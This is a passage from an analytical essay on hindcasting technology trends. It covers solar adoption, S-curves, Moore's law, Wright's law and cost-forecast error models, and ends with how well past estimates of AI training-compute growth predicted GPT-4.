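| 2020 | 720 | 139 | 2,000 |
| 2023 | 1,400 | 170 | 6,700 |

By 2023 the first path was about eight times too low and the second almost five times too high. Alexander writes that the amount of solar power deployed grew at the same rate every year, but total capacity grew by about 44% a year from 2009 to 2016 and only 25% a year from 2016 to 2023. Annual additions still rose because the lower percentage applied to a much larger total.

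An analyst in 2016 could have noticed this slowdown and fitted a logistic curve to it. Solar capacity was about 15 GW in 2008, 100 GW in 2012 and 300 GW in 2016, and the only logistic through those three points has a ceiling of roughly 400 GW. The slowdown was real, but the world passed that ceiling by 2018. The same calculation with the figures for 2015, 2019 and 2023 (225, 600 and 1,400 GW) gives a ceiling of about 4,600 GW, and lowering the 2019 figure to 590 GW raises the ceiling to 5,900 GW. The IEA's method was therefore not the only one that would have predicted an end to solar growth too early.

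### S-curves for wind and solar in each country

Global totals combine countries at very different stages of adoption. In *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power*, Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues (2021) fitted S-curves for each country and looked for countries where growth had stopped accelerating. They measured growth as a share of each country's total electricity supply to make large and small countries comparable. At its fastest, onshore wind typically added 0.8% of the electricity supply per year, and solar 0.6%.

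Those rates are low compared with what climate plans require. In half of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C, wind grows worldwide by more than 1.3% of supply a year and solar by more than 1.4%. Cherp and colleagues add that countries which started later went through the stages of adoption faster but did not reach higher maximum rates. This counts against the hope that latecomers would learn from the pioneers and so speed up the world average.

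They estimate the maximum slope, which avoids some of the trouble with ceilings. The maximum slope of a logistic curve is *rK*/4, where *r* is the initial growth rate and *K* is the ceiling. It is 0.8% a year both for a ceiling of 10% of the electricity supply with an *r* of 0.32 and for a ceiling of 20% with an *r* of 0.16. Data from around the inflection point can therefore be enough to estimate the maximum slope even when the ceiling is uncertain by a factor of two. The errors that Van den Bulte and Lilien found in *K* and *q* also partly cancel in the product *rK*.

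But the method can identify a maximum only if growth follows an S-curve. The Breakthrough Institute's *Can Renewables Grow as Fast as in Climate Scenarios?* describes S-curve growth as the premise of its analysis. If growth can pick up again after a pause, the apparent maximum may be only the first peak.

Later work found such pauses in the growth of renewables. In 2026 Jakhmola reported in *Rethinking S-curves for policy-driven energy technologies* that renewables in a typical country accelerate only briefly after take-off, until they supply around 3% of electricity. Their growth then speeds up and slows down but stays fairly steady for a long time, at an average rate below the first peak. An analyst who mistook the end of the acceleration for the inflection point of a logistic curve, which falls at half the ceiling, would put the ceiling at about 6% of electricity, whereas Denmark gets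 more than half of its electricity from wind.

Jakhmola also ran hindcasts, in which measures designed for the separate phases of growth predicted the held-out years better than fitted S-curve parameters or year-on-year trends did. The peak growth of the leading countries gave a reliable upper bound on growth worldwide. The hindcasts therefore support an important part of the 2021 findings, that the leading countries' fastest growth is informative, but they undermine the use of the fitted curve to predict what each country does next.

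Three of the 2021 team then helped to replace the S-curve with a probabilistic model. In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (2026), Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues use the record of early adopters, including long periods of steady growth and sudden bursts, to simulate how growth could continue elsewhere. In their central projections, wind and solar grow about as fast as in pathways that limit warming to 2°C, and faster than in scenarios with current policies. At the COP28 climate summit in 2023, governments pledged to triple renewable capacity by 2030. That target is near the 95th percentile of the projections, which means it has roughly a 5% chance under the model. This is a forecast rather than a retrodiction, and it can be checked soon after 2030.

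### A ceiling that can be counted

Adoption researchers have an advantage over those who study AI capabilities because they can count the possible adopters without looking at the growth curve. If a country has ten million households, and each needs one washing machine, the ceiling can't be far above ten million, however fast sales are growing. *Forecasting distributed energy resources adoption for power systems* (Willems, Sekar and colleagues, 2022) applied a modified Bass model to one such market, home solar panels, and predicted the number of systems with an average error below 20%.

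The number of possible buyers limits adoption, but adoption may stop well short of it. Trappey and Wu point out that a computer game can lose its market to another game after reaching only 10% of possible buyers. A ceiling of 100% is therefore almost uninformative for a game, though it is sensible for a durable product that everyone wants.

A count of potential users can also be too low if people find new uses for the product. MacRae describes how satellite navigation first served hikers, surveyors and the military on dedicated devices. Those markets filled up quickly, but then the technology moved into smartphones and motorists began using it. Even an accurate count of hikers, surveyors and soldiers would have set the ceiling too low. Similarly, anyone who expected one mobile phone to replace each household's fixed line would have forecast too few phones, because each member of the household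 wanted their own.

Adoption models suit trends in AI use better than trends in AI ability. The number of people who use chatbots has a known ceiling, and the Bass model applies to it about as well as it does to telephones. Training compute, the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index don't count adopters, though money, chips and electricity do limit training compute. Nobody can survey the tasks that future systems will manage the way a firm surveys its future customers, so an analyst who fits a logistic to these measures has to estimate the ceiling from the data being fitted. The adoption studies show that such estimates can be badly wrong even when a ceiling certainly exists.

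Firms with no sales data borrow *p* and *q* from similar products whose adoption is already complete. Lilien and colleagues warn that this makes forecasts too favourable, because most products with good records are ones that succeeded. Choosing the right comparison also takes careful judgment. Someone forecasting AI with a borrowed growth curve faces both difficulties, and has to take the curve from technologies whose performance, rather than number of owners, grew for decades.

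## Moore's law and the costs of other technologies

Computer chips improved exponentially for decades, and the first well-known forecast of their progress is old enough to check against what happened. Gordon Moore made it in 1965, when he ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chipmaker.

### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, started from manufacturing costs. A chip with more components (transistors, resistors, diodes and capacitors) costs little more to make, so each component gets cheaper. But a more crowded chip is more likely to have a flaw that ruins it, so at any given time a certain number of components gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put this number at about 50 in 1965 and noted that it had roughly doubled every year. Another ten years of doubling would take it to 65,000 in 1975.

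According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through only five points from 1959 to 1964, the first of which was a single transistor. He was using about six doublings to forecast ten more. But he also checked that the result was physically possible. Manufacturers could already fit 500 components along an inch of silicon, or 250,000 in a square inch, so the 65,000 he forecast would need only about a quarter of a square inch.

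In 1975 the most complex chip on Moore's chart was a new Intel memory, a charge-coupled device (CCD) that stored 16,384 bits. Moore (1995) counted it as 32,000 components in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, half the number he had forecast. The number of components had doubled nine times in ten years instead of ten. His forecast was still very good, since a doubling every two years would have given only about 2,000 components, 16 times too few.

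The forecast's score depends on which chip is used, though. Moore's forecast was about the chip with the lowest cost per component, and Intel stopped making the CCD memory after a few months. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Tuomi concludes that the forecast was wrong, noting that Intel's 8080 microprocessor, from about the same time, had only 4,500 transistors. But he also mentions a more ordinary 16-kilobit memory chip that Intel introduced in 1975. It had about 16,000 transistors and as many capacitors, again about 32,000 components, so Moore's result didn't depend on one unusual product.

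The years between 1965 and 1975 fitted Moore's prediction less well. Mollick (2006) noticed that Moore's 1975 chart has no chips from 1965 to 1968. Moore explained in 1979 that it was hard to find any products from those years that came close to the potential limit. The chips that companies were selling then would have fallen below his line. A hindcast scored every year would have recorded several failures before the success in 1975.

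Another forecast from the time did worse. Burg and Ausubel mention in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (2021) that Moore's counterpart at Texas Instruments became famous for a 1964 forecast of logic-gate production ten years ahead, which proved far too low.

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the growth since 1959 into its causes, which was more useful than extending the trend line again.

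| Cause of growth, 1959–1975 | Increase | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20-fold | 4.3 |
| Finer lines | 32-fold | 5.0 |
| "Cleverness" in using the space | about 100-fold | 6.6 |
| All three | about 64,000-fold | 16 |

Moore saw no reason for the first two trends to slow soon. The third, cleverness, meant filling space that earlier designs had wasted, and the charge-coupled device (CCD) had almost none left. He thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. The first two trends had produced 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months. Moore forecast a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

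Tuomi objects that these calculations treat the chip as having 64,000 components when Moore's chart shows about 32,000. He is right, but the correction only reduces the cleverness factor from 100 to 50, and the gains from cleverness were running out with either figure.

A hindcast of the total number of components would not have predicted the slowdown, because the total had grown at about the same rate for 16 years. Moore could predict it because he knew what had caused the growth and that one of the causes was nearly exhausted.

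Moore predicted the new rate correctly but expected the slowdown to come later than it did. He knew that Intel was about to launch CCD memories with four times the capacity and was working on a still larger one, so he assumed that yearly doubling would last until about 1980. Then engineers discovered that radiation from the chips' packaging was erasing stored bits, and that CCDs were especially sensitive to it. Intel never sold the new memories, and growth slowed immediately.

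Doubling every year until 1980 and every two years after that would have meant about 6 million components in 1985. Doubling every two years from 1975 gives only 1 million. Moore admitted in 1995 that he would have done better to trust his calculation and ignore what he knew about the coming products.

### The changing meaning of the law

Moore made two forecasts, but "Moore's law" came to mean much more. Tuomi traced how other people restated it, often crediting Moore with the new version. The most popular version had a doubling time of 18 months, which Moore denied proposing. The next table compares five versions with the record.

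| What doubles | Stated doubling time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Components on the chip with the lowest cost per component (Moore, 1965) | 12 months | About 13 months to 1975, if the CCD counts |
| Components on the most complex chip (Moore, 1975) | 24 months by about 1980 | About right, but the slowdown came early |
| Transistors on a chip | 18 months | About 24 months for Intel processors, 1971–2000 |
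| Instructions per second | 18 months | Over three years for Intel processors, for most of the period from 1971 to the early 1990s |
| Computing power per dollar | 18 months | 50 months in 1976–1989, then 28, then 24 in the late 1990s |

These doubling times give very different predictions over a long period. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971. Doubling every 18 months would have produced about 1.5 billion by 2000, but that year's Pentium 4 had 42 million. Doubling every two years would have produced 52 million, which is only 24% too high.

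Tuomi argues that Moore's law "never was valid", because even transistor counts did not grow steadily. The number of transistors in Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386, and every 54 months in the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families. Then the count jumped, mainly because Intel moved fast memory onto the processor chip. A Celeron released in June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and a version with added memory, released a couple of months later, had 19 million.

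Growth in transistor counts and density was still close to exponential over the long run, whatever people called it. Burg and Ausubel fitted transistors per chip from 1959 to 2013 and found doubling times of 14 months in an early phase and 25 months in a later one, close to Moore's two figures. Mollick plotted the density of 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that it doubled about every 26 months. Density leaves out the effect of larger chips, so this growth came from packing transistors more closely.

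No single exponential describes the whole record, and Tuomi shows that people defended Moore's law by switching between measures and doubling times. But his standard is too strict for forecasting. A rule that misses by 24% after a 19,000-fold increase is very useful, even if it does badly in some five-year periods. The switching matters more for retrodiction, because with five measures and doubling times from one to two years, an analyst can nearly always find a version of the law that fits the past data.

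### Transistor counts and clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it completes each second. Clock speeds rose alongside transistor counts for more than thirty years, then stopped rising around 2004 while transistor counts kept growing.

Suppose an analyst in 1999 compared two Intel chips. The 80486 of 1989 had 1.2 million transistors and ran at 25 megahertz (MHz). A Pentium III of 1999 had 28 million and ran at 733 MHz. The number of transistors had grown by 37% a year and clock speed by 40%. The table extends both trends and compares them with later Intel desktop processors.

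| Year and processor | Transistors, forecast | Transistors, actual | Clock speed, forecast | Clock speed, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, Pentium 4 | 135 million | 125 million | 4.0 GHz | 3.8 GHz |
| 2009, Core i7 | 650 million | 731 million | 21 GHz | 3.3 GHz |
| 2014, Core i7 | 3.2 billion | 2.6 billion | 116 GHz | 3.0 GHz |

The forecast of clock speed was even more accurate than the one for transistors after five years, but it was more than six times too high after ten years and almost 40 times too high after fifteen. Intel sold other processors in 2014 with higher clock speeds, but none ran much above 4 GHz. The forecast for transistors was never off by more than about a fifth.

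A hindcast in 1999 would have given no warning of a slowdown. A 1994 Pentium had 3.2 million transistors and ran at 100 MHz. Extending the growth from 1989 to 1994 for another five years gives 8.5 million transistors and 400 MHz for 1999. Both figures are too low, so the exponential would have seemed to underestimate growth. A logistic curve could not have helped either, because clock speed had grown faster in the second half of the decade than in the first, and a logistic fitted to points like those has no ceiling.

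The two trends looked alike because smaller transistors drove both of them. If engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by 30%, it takes up half the area. It can also switch about 1.43 times as fast, on a voltage 30% lower, and its capacitance (the charge it needs per volt) falls by 30%. The power it uses is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × clock speed,

which changes by a factor of 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or 0.49. Each transistor uses half the power in half the area, so the chip gets no hotter for its size. Moore had noted in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit area, and Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the full rule in 1974.

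By the early 2000s, chipmakers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors that work at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. If the voltage stays the same, each smaller, faster transistor uses as much power as the one it replaces but takes up half the area, so the heat per unit area doubles. Keeping the clock speed constant limits the increase to about 40%, which designers could handle with better cooling and by switching off idle parts of the chip. They therefore kept adding transistors and used many of them for extra processor cores rather than raising the clock speed.

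Engineers saw the warning signs in the voltages and temperatures. Pat Gelsinger of Intel said in 2001 that if trends continued, chips would soon produce as much heat per unit area as a nuclear reactor. An analyst who had only the clock speeds could not have known this. Measures of hard drives also improved at different rates. The Computer History Museum's *2015* notes that speed improved much more slowly than the others, because a disk has to turn and an arm has to move before the drive can read anything.

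### A chain of S-curves

An exponential trend can also be made up of parts that each level off. Burg and Ausubel looked for such parts in chip density (transistors per square millimetre), using the densest Fairchild or Intel product for each year from 1959 to 2013. They compared a model with two exponential phases, one with two logistic curves and one with six.

In the six-curve model, density typically rises about tenfold in around six years and then hardly grows for at least three.

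| Midpoint of the pulse | Transistors per square millimetre where it levels off |
|---|---|
| 1966 | 18 |
| 1972 | 350 |
| 1980 | 2,800 |
| 1991 | 31,000 |
| 1999 | 680,000 |
| 2008 | about 9 million |

Burg and Ausubel tentatively link the pulses to particular inventions, such as a new type of transistor in the 1960s and deep ultraviolet lithography in the 1990s. An analyst who fitted a single logistic curve during any of the first five plateaus would have found an apparent ceiling, but density then rose past it by a factor of 8 to 22 in the next pulse alone.

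A chain like this can look exponential. Suppose a new logistic pulse arrives every eight years, each with a ceiling ten times the last, and the pulses are added together. Eight years later, every pulse has a successor ten times as large at the same stage, so the total has grown exactly tenfold, an average of 33% a year. If each pulse starts out growing at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, about the average that Burg and Ausubel found, the total stays within about 20% of a steady exponential. Deviations of that size would be hard to see on a logarithmic chart covering forty years.

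*The real cost of sequencing*, an article on the falling cost of reading DNA, describes Moore's law and similar trends in the same way. A recent model of AI progress multiplies S-curves instead of adding them. The idea explains how exponential growth can continue for a long time when every individual technique has limits, but not why the next pulse should arrive on time, or at all. I assumed a regular supply of pulses in the example, and a forecaster who extends the total is making the same assumption.

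The evidence for exactly six pulses is weaker than it looks. On a small-sample version of AIC, where lower is better, the two exponentials scored −26, the two logistics −40 and the six logistics −46. These are in-sample scores, and six logistics have 18 parameters for at most 55 yearly values. Before fitting the curves, Burg and Ausubel used an algorithm to find steep stretches followed by flat ones, so some staircase pattern was bound to appear. The flat stretches may partly reflect Intel's launch schedule. A hindcast that fitted the first four pulses and tried to predict the fifth would have been a better test, but Burg and Ausubel do not report one.

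They also fitted a logistic curve to the midpoints of the six pulses, which suggested that density would saturate after one or two more. They call this a speculative leap, and it has the usual problems of a ceiling estimated from a few points. In 2022 the chip designer Nvidia released a processor, the H100, with about 98 million transistors per square millimetre, eleven times the level of the sixth plateau. One more pulse has therefore probably happened already, though in chips that another company, TSMC, manufactured. This is consistent with both the projection and continued exponential growth.

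### Industry roadmaps

Chip progress may have been so regular partly because the industry planned it that way. By 1995 the American chipmakers' association had published a technology roadmap that extended to 2010, and an international version later replaced it. A company that expects its rivals to double their transistor counts in two years has to do the same or lose customers. Its suppliers of lithography machines and materials also need a common timetable, because a new generation of chips cannot be made until every essential machine is ready.

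Mollick calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy, but only from about the end of the 1970s, when chipmakers settled on a few standard products and processes and foreign competition became intense. Moore told him that probably nobody was planning their business around the 1975 forecast. Tuomi disputes that the law drove the industry at all. He credits new markets, such as calculators, personal computers and the internet, which restored demand each time it ran short. The success of the 1965 forecast is easier to explain with Tuomi's account, since chipmakers had no roadmap to follow then.

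If companies aim at a trend, a hindcast will make it look more dependable than it is. The past values will lie close to the line because people worked to put them there, and they may have had to work harder every year. This increase in effort is visible in the cost of making chips but not in the transistor count. Moore reported in 1995 that a typical production machine had cost about $12,000 in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million. The cost of a new factory was about to pass $2 billion.

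Moore concluded from this that growth in the chip industry's revenue had to slow, and spending on new factories with it. The industry's revenue had been about 0.1% of world output in 1986, and on its existing trend it would reach 1% by about 2005 and 10% by about 2025. He thought that much more than 1% was implausible. The share was only about 0.6% in 2024. Moore could reason about a ceiling in this case because no industry can exceed 100% of world output, and even the largest industries of the past had stayed far below that.

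Planning can't keep a trend going past a physical limit. Intel expected the Pentium 4's design to reach 10 GHz eventually and had strong commercial reasons to get there, but the design never did.

### Hindcasts of many technologies

We can't tell from one famous technology how often exponential improvement lasts. In 2013 Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and two colleagues published a broader test, with hindcasts of the costs of 62 technologies. They compared several formulas, including Moore's law and Wright's law. Under Moore's law, in this general sense, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which dates from 1936, it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

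Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes the study's estimate that the square root of the logarithmic error rose linearly with the forecast distance, at a typical rate of 2.5% a year. Errors therefore grew at an increasing rate as forecasts reached further ahead, but from a low base.

Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart because production often grows exponentially. Suppose cost falls by 20% with each doubling of total production, as Wright's law describes, and total production grows by 40% a year. Total production then doubles about every two years, and cost falls by 10% a year, a constant rate that also fits Moore's law. The laws' predictions differ only when production growth changes. If it slowed to 10% a year, Wright's law would predict a fall in cost of only 3% a year, while Moore's law would still predict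 10%.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* found that Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's law in hindcasts, and that the two usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Historical forecasts therefore barely distinguish the two laws, although the choice between them matters a great deal for policy, since only Wright's law implies that buying more of a technology makes it cheaper.

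### Predicting the size of the error

Farmer and Lafond's 2015 hindcasts of 53 technologies had a further aim, which was to predict how large the errors of a forecast would be. Their model is the random walk with drift. If *y* is the logarithm of cost, then

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + *n*(*t*),

where μ is the average yearly change, negative for a technology that is getting cheaper, and *n*(*t*) is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. (This *K* is a measure of noise and has nothing to do with a ceiling.)

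A forecast τ years ahead goes wrong for two reasons. New shocks accumulate, and since they are independent, their variances add up to *K*²τ. The estimate of μ is also slightly wrong, because it comes from only *m* past changes. Its variance is *K*²/*m*, and the mistake repeats every year, so it contributes *K*²τ²/*m*. The total is

error variance = *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*).

Most of the error in short-range forecasts comes from new shocks. Uncertainty about the trend contributes as much as the shocks when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back, and contributes more beyond that.

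Farmer and Lafond applied this to solar modules, which had fallen in price by about 10% a year since 1980 and cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. With μ at −0.10, *K* at 0.15 and 33 past changes, the calculation for 2030 goes as follows:

1. The logarithm of the price should fall by 17 × 0.10, or 1.7. The median forecast is therefore $0.82 × exp(−1.7), or about 15 cents.
2. The error variance is 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33), or 0.58, so the standard error is 0.76.
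3. A price above the 2013 level would need an error of 1.7, which is 2.2 standard errors. The chance of that is about 1%.

Farmer and Lafond give 5% instead, because they found that real errors were larger than this formula predicts. Unusually good or bad years tend to come in runs, so they added a parameter, θ, for the correlation between successive shocks. With θ at 0.63, the standard error for 2030 rises to 1.03, and the 95% range is about 2 cents to $1.20.

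Solar module prices have so far fallen further than the method's median forecast. The median for 2024 was 27 cents, but by the end of that year Chinese manufacturers were selling modules for around 10 cents, or about 7 cents in 2013 dollars. That is still inside the 95% range, which went down to about 6 cents. Prices in other markets were higher and closer to the median.

Across all 53 technologies, the model without θ predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. With θ at 0.63, it matched them closely for forecasts of nearly every length from one year to twenty, and the distribution of the real errors had the predicted shape too. But Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched these errors. When they estimated the correlation directly from the cost data, they got about 0.25, and their tests rejected that value.

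The fit of a single number to twenty forecast distances is still impressive, since it could easily have failed. But the gap between 0.25 and 0.63 suggests that something besides correlated shocks causes forecast errors. Changes in the underlying rate of improvement are an obvious possibility. Farmer and Lafond say their data contain several clear trend breaks, which they did not model separately.

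They also found that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. The yearly noise *K* was roughly 0.02 plus three-quarters of the rate of improvement. Milk production costs fell by about 2% a year, with a *K* of 0.02. Transistor costs fell by about 0.50 a year in logarithms, with a *K* of 0.24. Forecasters who extend a very fast trend should therefore allow for much larger errors than they would for an average technology.

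Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, checked earlier model and expert forecasts of energy costs against 2019 prices. The models' median forecasts were closer than the experts', and their ranges contained the true value more often. But nearly all the forecasts from both were too pessimistic about progress.

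### Which technologies get into the data

Farmer and Lafond took most of their data from a Santa Fe Institute database, whose compilers included the cost records they could find in the literature. People rarely keep long cost records for products that fail, so most failures could not have been included.

Farmer and Lafond then removed near-duplicates, which left 66 technologies, and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 included crude oil, petrol, maize and refined sugar, as well as nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen by about 13% a year in the data. This filter makes sense for a study of improving technologies, but it used the whole record, including the years that the hindcasts were supposed to predict. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known to exclude nuclear power. For decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too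 low by roughly a factor of three.

The results therefore apply to technologies that we already know improved overall. For a new technology, the chance that improvement will stop or reverse is probably higher than the formula implies. Farmer and Lafond tested their results by repeatedly dropping half of the 53 technologies at random, and little changed. This shows that no small group of technologies produced the result, but it can't correct for technologies missing from the dataset.

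The mix of technologies is also narrow. Of the 53, 39 are chemicals or metals, and many of the chemical records stop in the early 1970s because they come from a book published in 1972. Those records therefore miss a severe test of the trend. The price of oil, the raw material for most plastics, roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974.

Most of the records are also too short to provide much evidence about whether progress levels off. Many cover only 10 to 20 years, and Farmer and Lafond had far fewer long-range forecasts to score than short-range ones. They found no significant tendency for forecasts up to 11 years ahead to be too high or too low. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than the exponential trend predicted.

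## Training compute

Laboratories buy training compute, so its growth depends on their budgets as well as on technology. Researchers have estimated the growth rate several times since 2018, and each new estimate also tests the earlier ones.

### Four estimates of the growth rate

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The trend ran from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that helped start the deep learning boom, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system published in October 2017 that used 300,000 times as much compute.

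The sample had only 15 systems. *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the part of OpenAI's post that explains the methods, says a result had to be relatively well known, use a lot of compute for its time, and come with enough information for an estimate. To estimate compute, OpenAI either counted the operations in the model or multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually a third. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. (A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.) OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

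Of the conditions for inclusion in OpenAI's trend, the requirement that a result use a lot of compute mattered most. In June 2017, Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and trained it with 0.089 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI left it out of the trend and put it in a separate list of important results that needed little compute. Training compute doubles about every 14 months on a line from AlexNet to the Transformer.

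A backcast would have shown that the trend was recent. Extended backward from AlexNet, the 3.4-month doubling time implies that the largest training run in early 1996 used a single arithmetic operation. OpenAI later added systems going back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years up to 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law, so the growth rate had already changed abruptly once.

*AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) added seven newer models and found that compute for the largest known runs had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov estimated that staying on the trend would have taken an experiment roughly 100 times the size of GPT-3. This understates the shortfall, since extending the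 3.4-month doubling from AlphaGo Zero to early 2021 gives a figure closer to 2,000 times GPT-3.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) covers 123 "milestone" models published between 1952 and 2022. A model qualified if it learned from data, its paper reported experiments, and it advanced the state of the art and was notable, for example by having more than 1,000 citations. Models from 2020 onward had not had time to collect citations, so the researchers chose those by judgement. They found that training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. They also separated out a group of very large models, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute doubled only every ten months.

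Epoch AI, which grew out of this work, repeated the analysis in May 2024 with a larger database. It estimated that training compute was growing by a factor of four to five a year, doubling every five to six months. It found similar rates for notable models and for frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest at release. In 2025, its running estimate was that training compute for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

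| Estimate | Models | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 well-known, compute-heavy results | 2012–2017 | 3.4 months |
| Lyzhov | Largest known runs | 2018–2021 | Over two years |
| Sevilla and colleagues, regular models | 72 milestone models | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months (95% interval 4.3 to 9.0) |
| Sevilla and colleagues, large models | 16 milestone models | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months (95% interval 7.7 to 17.1) |
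| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable models, and the ten largest at release | 2010–2024 | 5 to 6 months |

An S-curve fitted in 2021 to the largest training runs would have levelled off not far above GPT-3. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that it used 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, almost 70 times as many as GPT-3. Compute doubled about every five and a half months in the 34 months between the two models. The plateau that Lyzhov found was real, but it lasted only until other projects caught up with one exceptionally expensive project.

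### Extending the 2018 trend to GPT-4

The hindcast needs one starting value, one growth rate and one date.

1. AlexNet used about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Multiplying by 300,000 gives about 1,700 for AlphaGo Zero, or 1.5 × 10²³ operations.
2. GPT-4 came out 65 months after AlphaGo Zero.
3. At 3.4 months each, that is 19.1 doublings, or growth of about 570,000-fold.
4. The forecast for GPT-4 is therefore 8.5 × 10²⁸ operations.
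5. Epoch AI's estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵, so the forecast is about 4,000 times too high.

The next table repeats the calculation with the two slower rates.

| Doubling time | Growth in 65 months | Forecast for GPT-4 | Compared with Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 570,000-fold | 8.5 × 10²⁸ | 4,000 times too high |
| 6 months | 1,800-fold | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 13 times too high |
| 9.9 months | 95-fold | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | A third too low |

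Only the first row is a proper hindcast. The other two rates rely on data up to early 2022, so nobody could have fitted them in 2017. The ten-month rate also describes large models that came after AlphaGo, including some that Lyzhov had used to show the slowdown, so it already reflects most of that slowdown.

More data from the same years would not have corrected the forecast. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their own sample to the period from AlexNet to AlphaZero (AlphaGo Zero's successor, from December 2017), they estimated a doubling time of 3.7 months from 31 models. Their sample was twice as large as the one behind the forecast and used a different selection rule, but the estimate was nearly the same, and the forecast for GPT-4 would still have been about 1,400 times too high. The 95% interval ran from 2.8 to 6.2 months, and even a doubling time of 6.2 months would have made the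 forecast ten times too high.

### How outliers and selection changed the answer

Much of the error comes from the forecast's starting point rather than its growth rate. The trend line through those 31 models was at about 10²¹ operations at the end of 2017, and AlphaGo Zero was about 150 times above it. Starting from the line and keeping the 3.7-month doubling time gives 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations for March 2023, which is only six times too high.

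Starting from the latest observation usually worked better than starting from the fitted line in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, but it worked badly here because the latest observation, AlphaGo Zero, had a one-off budget. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate that it cost $35 million, compared with $4.6 million for GPT-3 three years later. The fitted line's better result is partly luck, because the line describes a typical milestone model and GPT-4 was one of the largest models of its time.

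The trend line fitted in 2022 put a typical milestone model at 6 × 10²² operations in February 2022, with compute doubling every 5.6 months. Extended 13 months, the line reaches 3 × 10²³ operations, about 70 times too low for GPT-4. The separate trend for large models was closer but still about ten times too low. An estimate that assumes compute doubles about every six months can therefore be 13 times too high or 70 times too low for the same model, depending on where the line starts.

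Sevilla and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between their growth rate and OpenAI's. A single trend may have slowed after 2017, or the large models may have formed a new trend, in which case OpenAI's line was steep because it began among ordinary models and ended among large ones. They prefer the second explanation, partly because companies had started to spend far more on a few projects. But they first picked out the large models by eye, then found a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice, and they say they are not confident in the distinction. Lower thresholds did not change the growth rates much. The lowest one they tried raised the number of large models from 20 to 32 and the doubling time of their compute from 10.3 to 11.6 months.

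In their figures, the training compute of all models together doubled every 3.7 months up to AlphaZero and every 4.5 months after it, but every 5.7 months over the whole period. This makes a single slowing trend hard to assess. The whole-period doubling time is longer because the trend line for the first period ends at 10²¹ operations and the line for the second begins at 5 × 10¹⁹, which is 95% lower. The later period has twice as many models, and many of them were probably smaller projects than the ones that had qualified before, so the drop does not mean that anyone's training runs shrank by that much.

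Restricting the sample to record-setters avoids that problem but gives a single outlier a large influence. With the two most compute-intensive AlphaGo systems included, there are seven records between 2016 and 2022 and the doubling time is 8.5 months (the text of the paper gives a year). Without them, there are nine records and the doubling time is 7.5 months. Removing the two models adds records because later models no longer have to exceed AlphaGo Zero's training compute. Sevilla and colleagues advise against fitting trends to record-setters for this reason.

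The right sample depends on the question. A forecaster who wants to know what a well-funded university group will use should look at typical notable models, while somebody worried about the most capable systems should look at the largest. Mixing the two samples can produce a growth figure that fits neither. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*, a summary of the 2022 paper, says that compute had grown 10-billion-fold since 2010 and was doubling every five to six months. Doubling every 5.7 months for twelve years gives only 40-million-fold growth. The larger number probably compares a small model from 2010 with a very large one from 2022.

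### Limits from cost, chips and power

A forecaster in 2018 could have rejected the 3.4-month doubling as a long-term forecast just by calculating the cost. If AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million and the price of computing halved every two years, a training run on the trend would have cost about $3 trillion by March 2023, and as much as the annual output of the United States by the spring of 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million.

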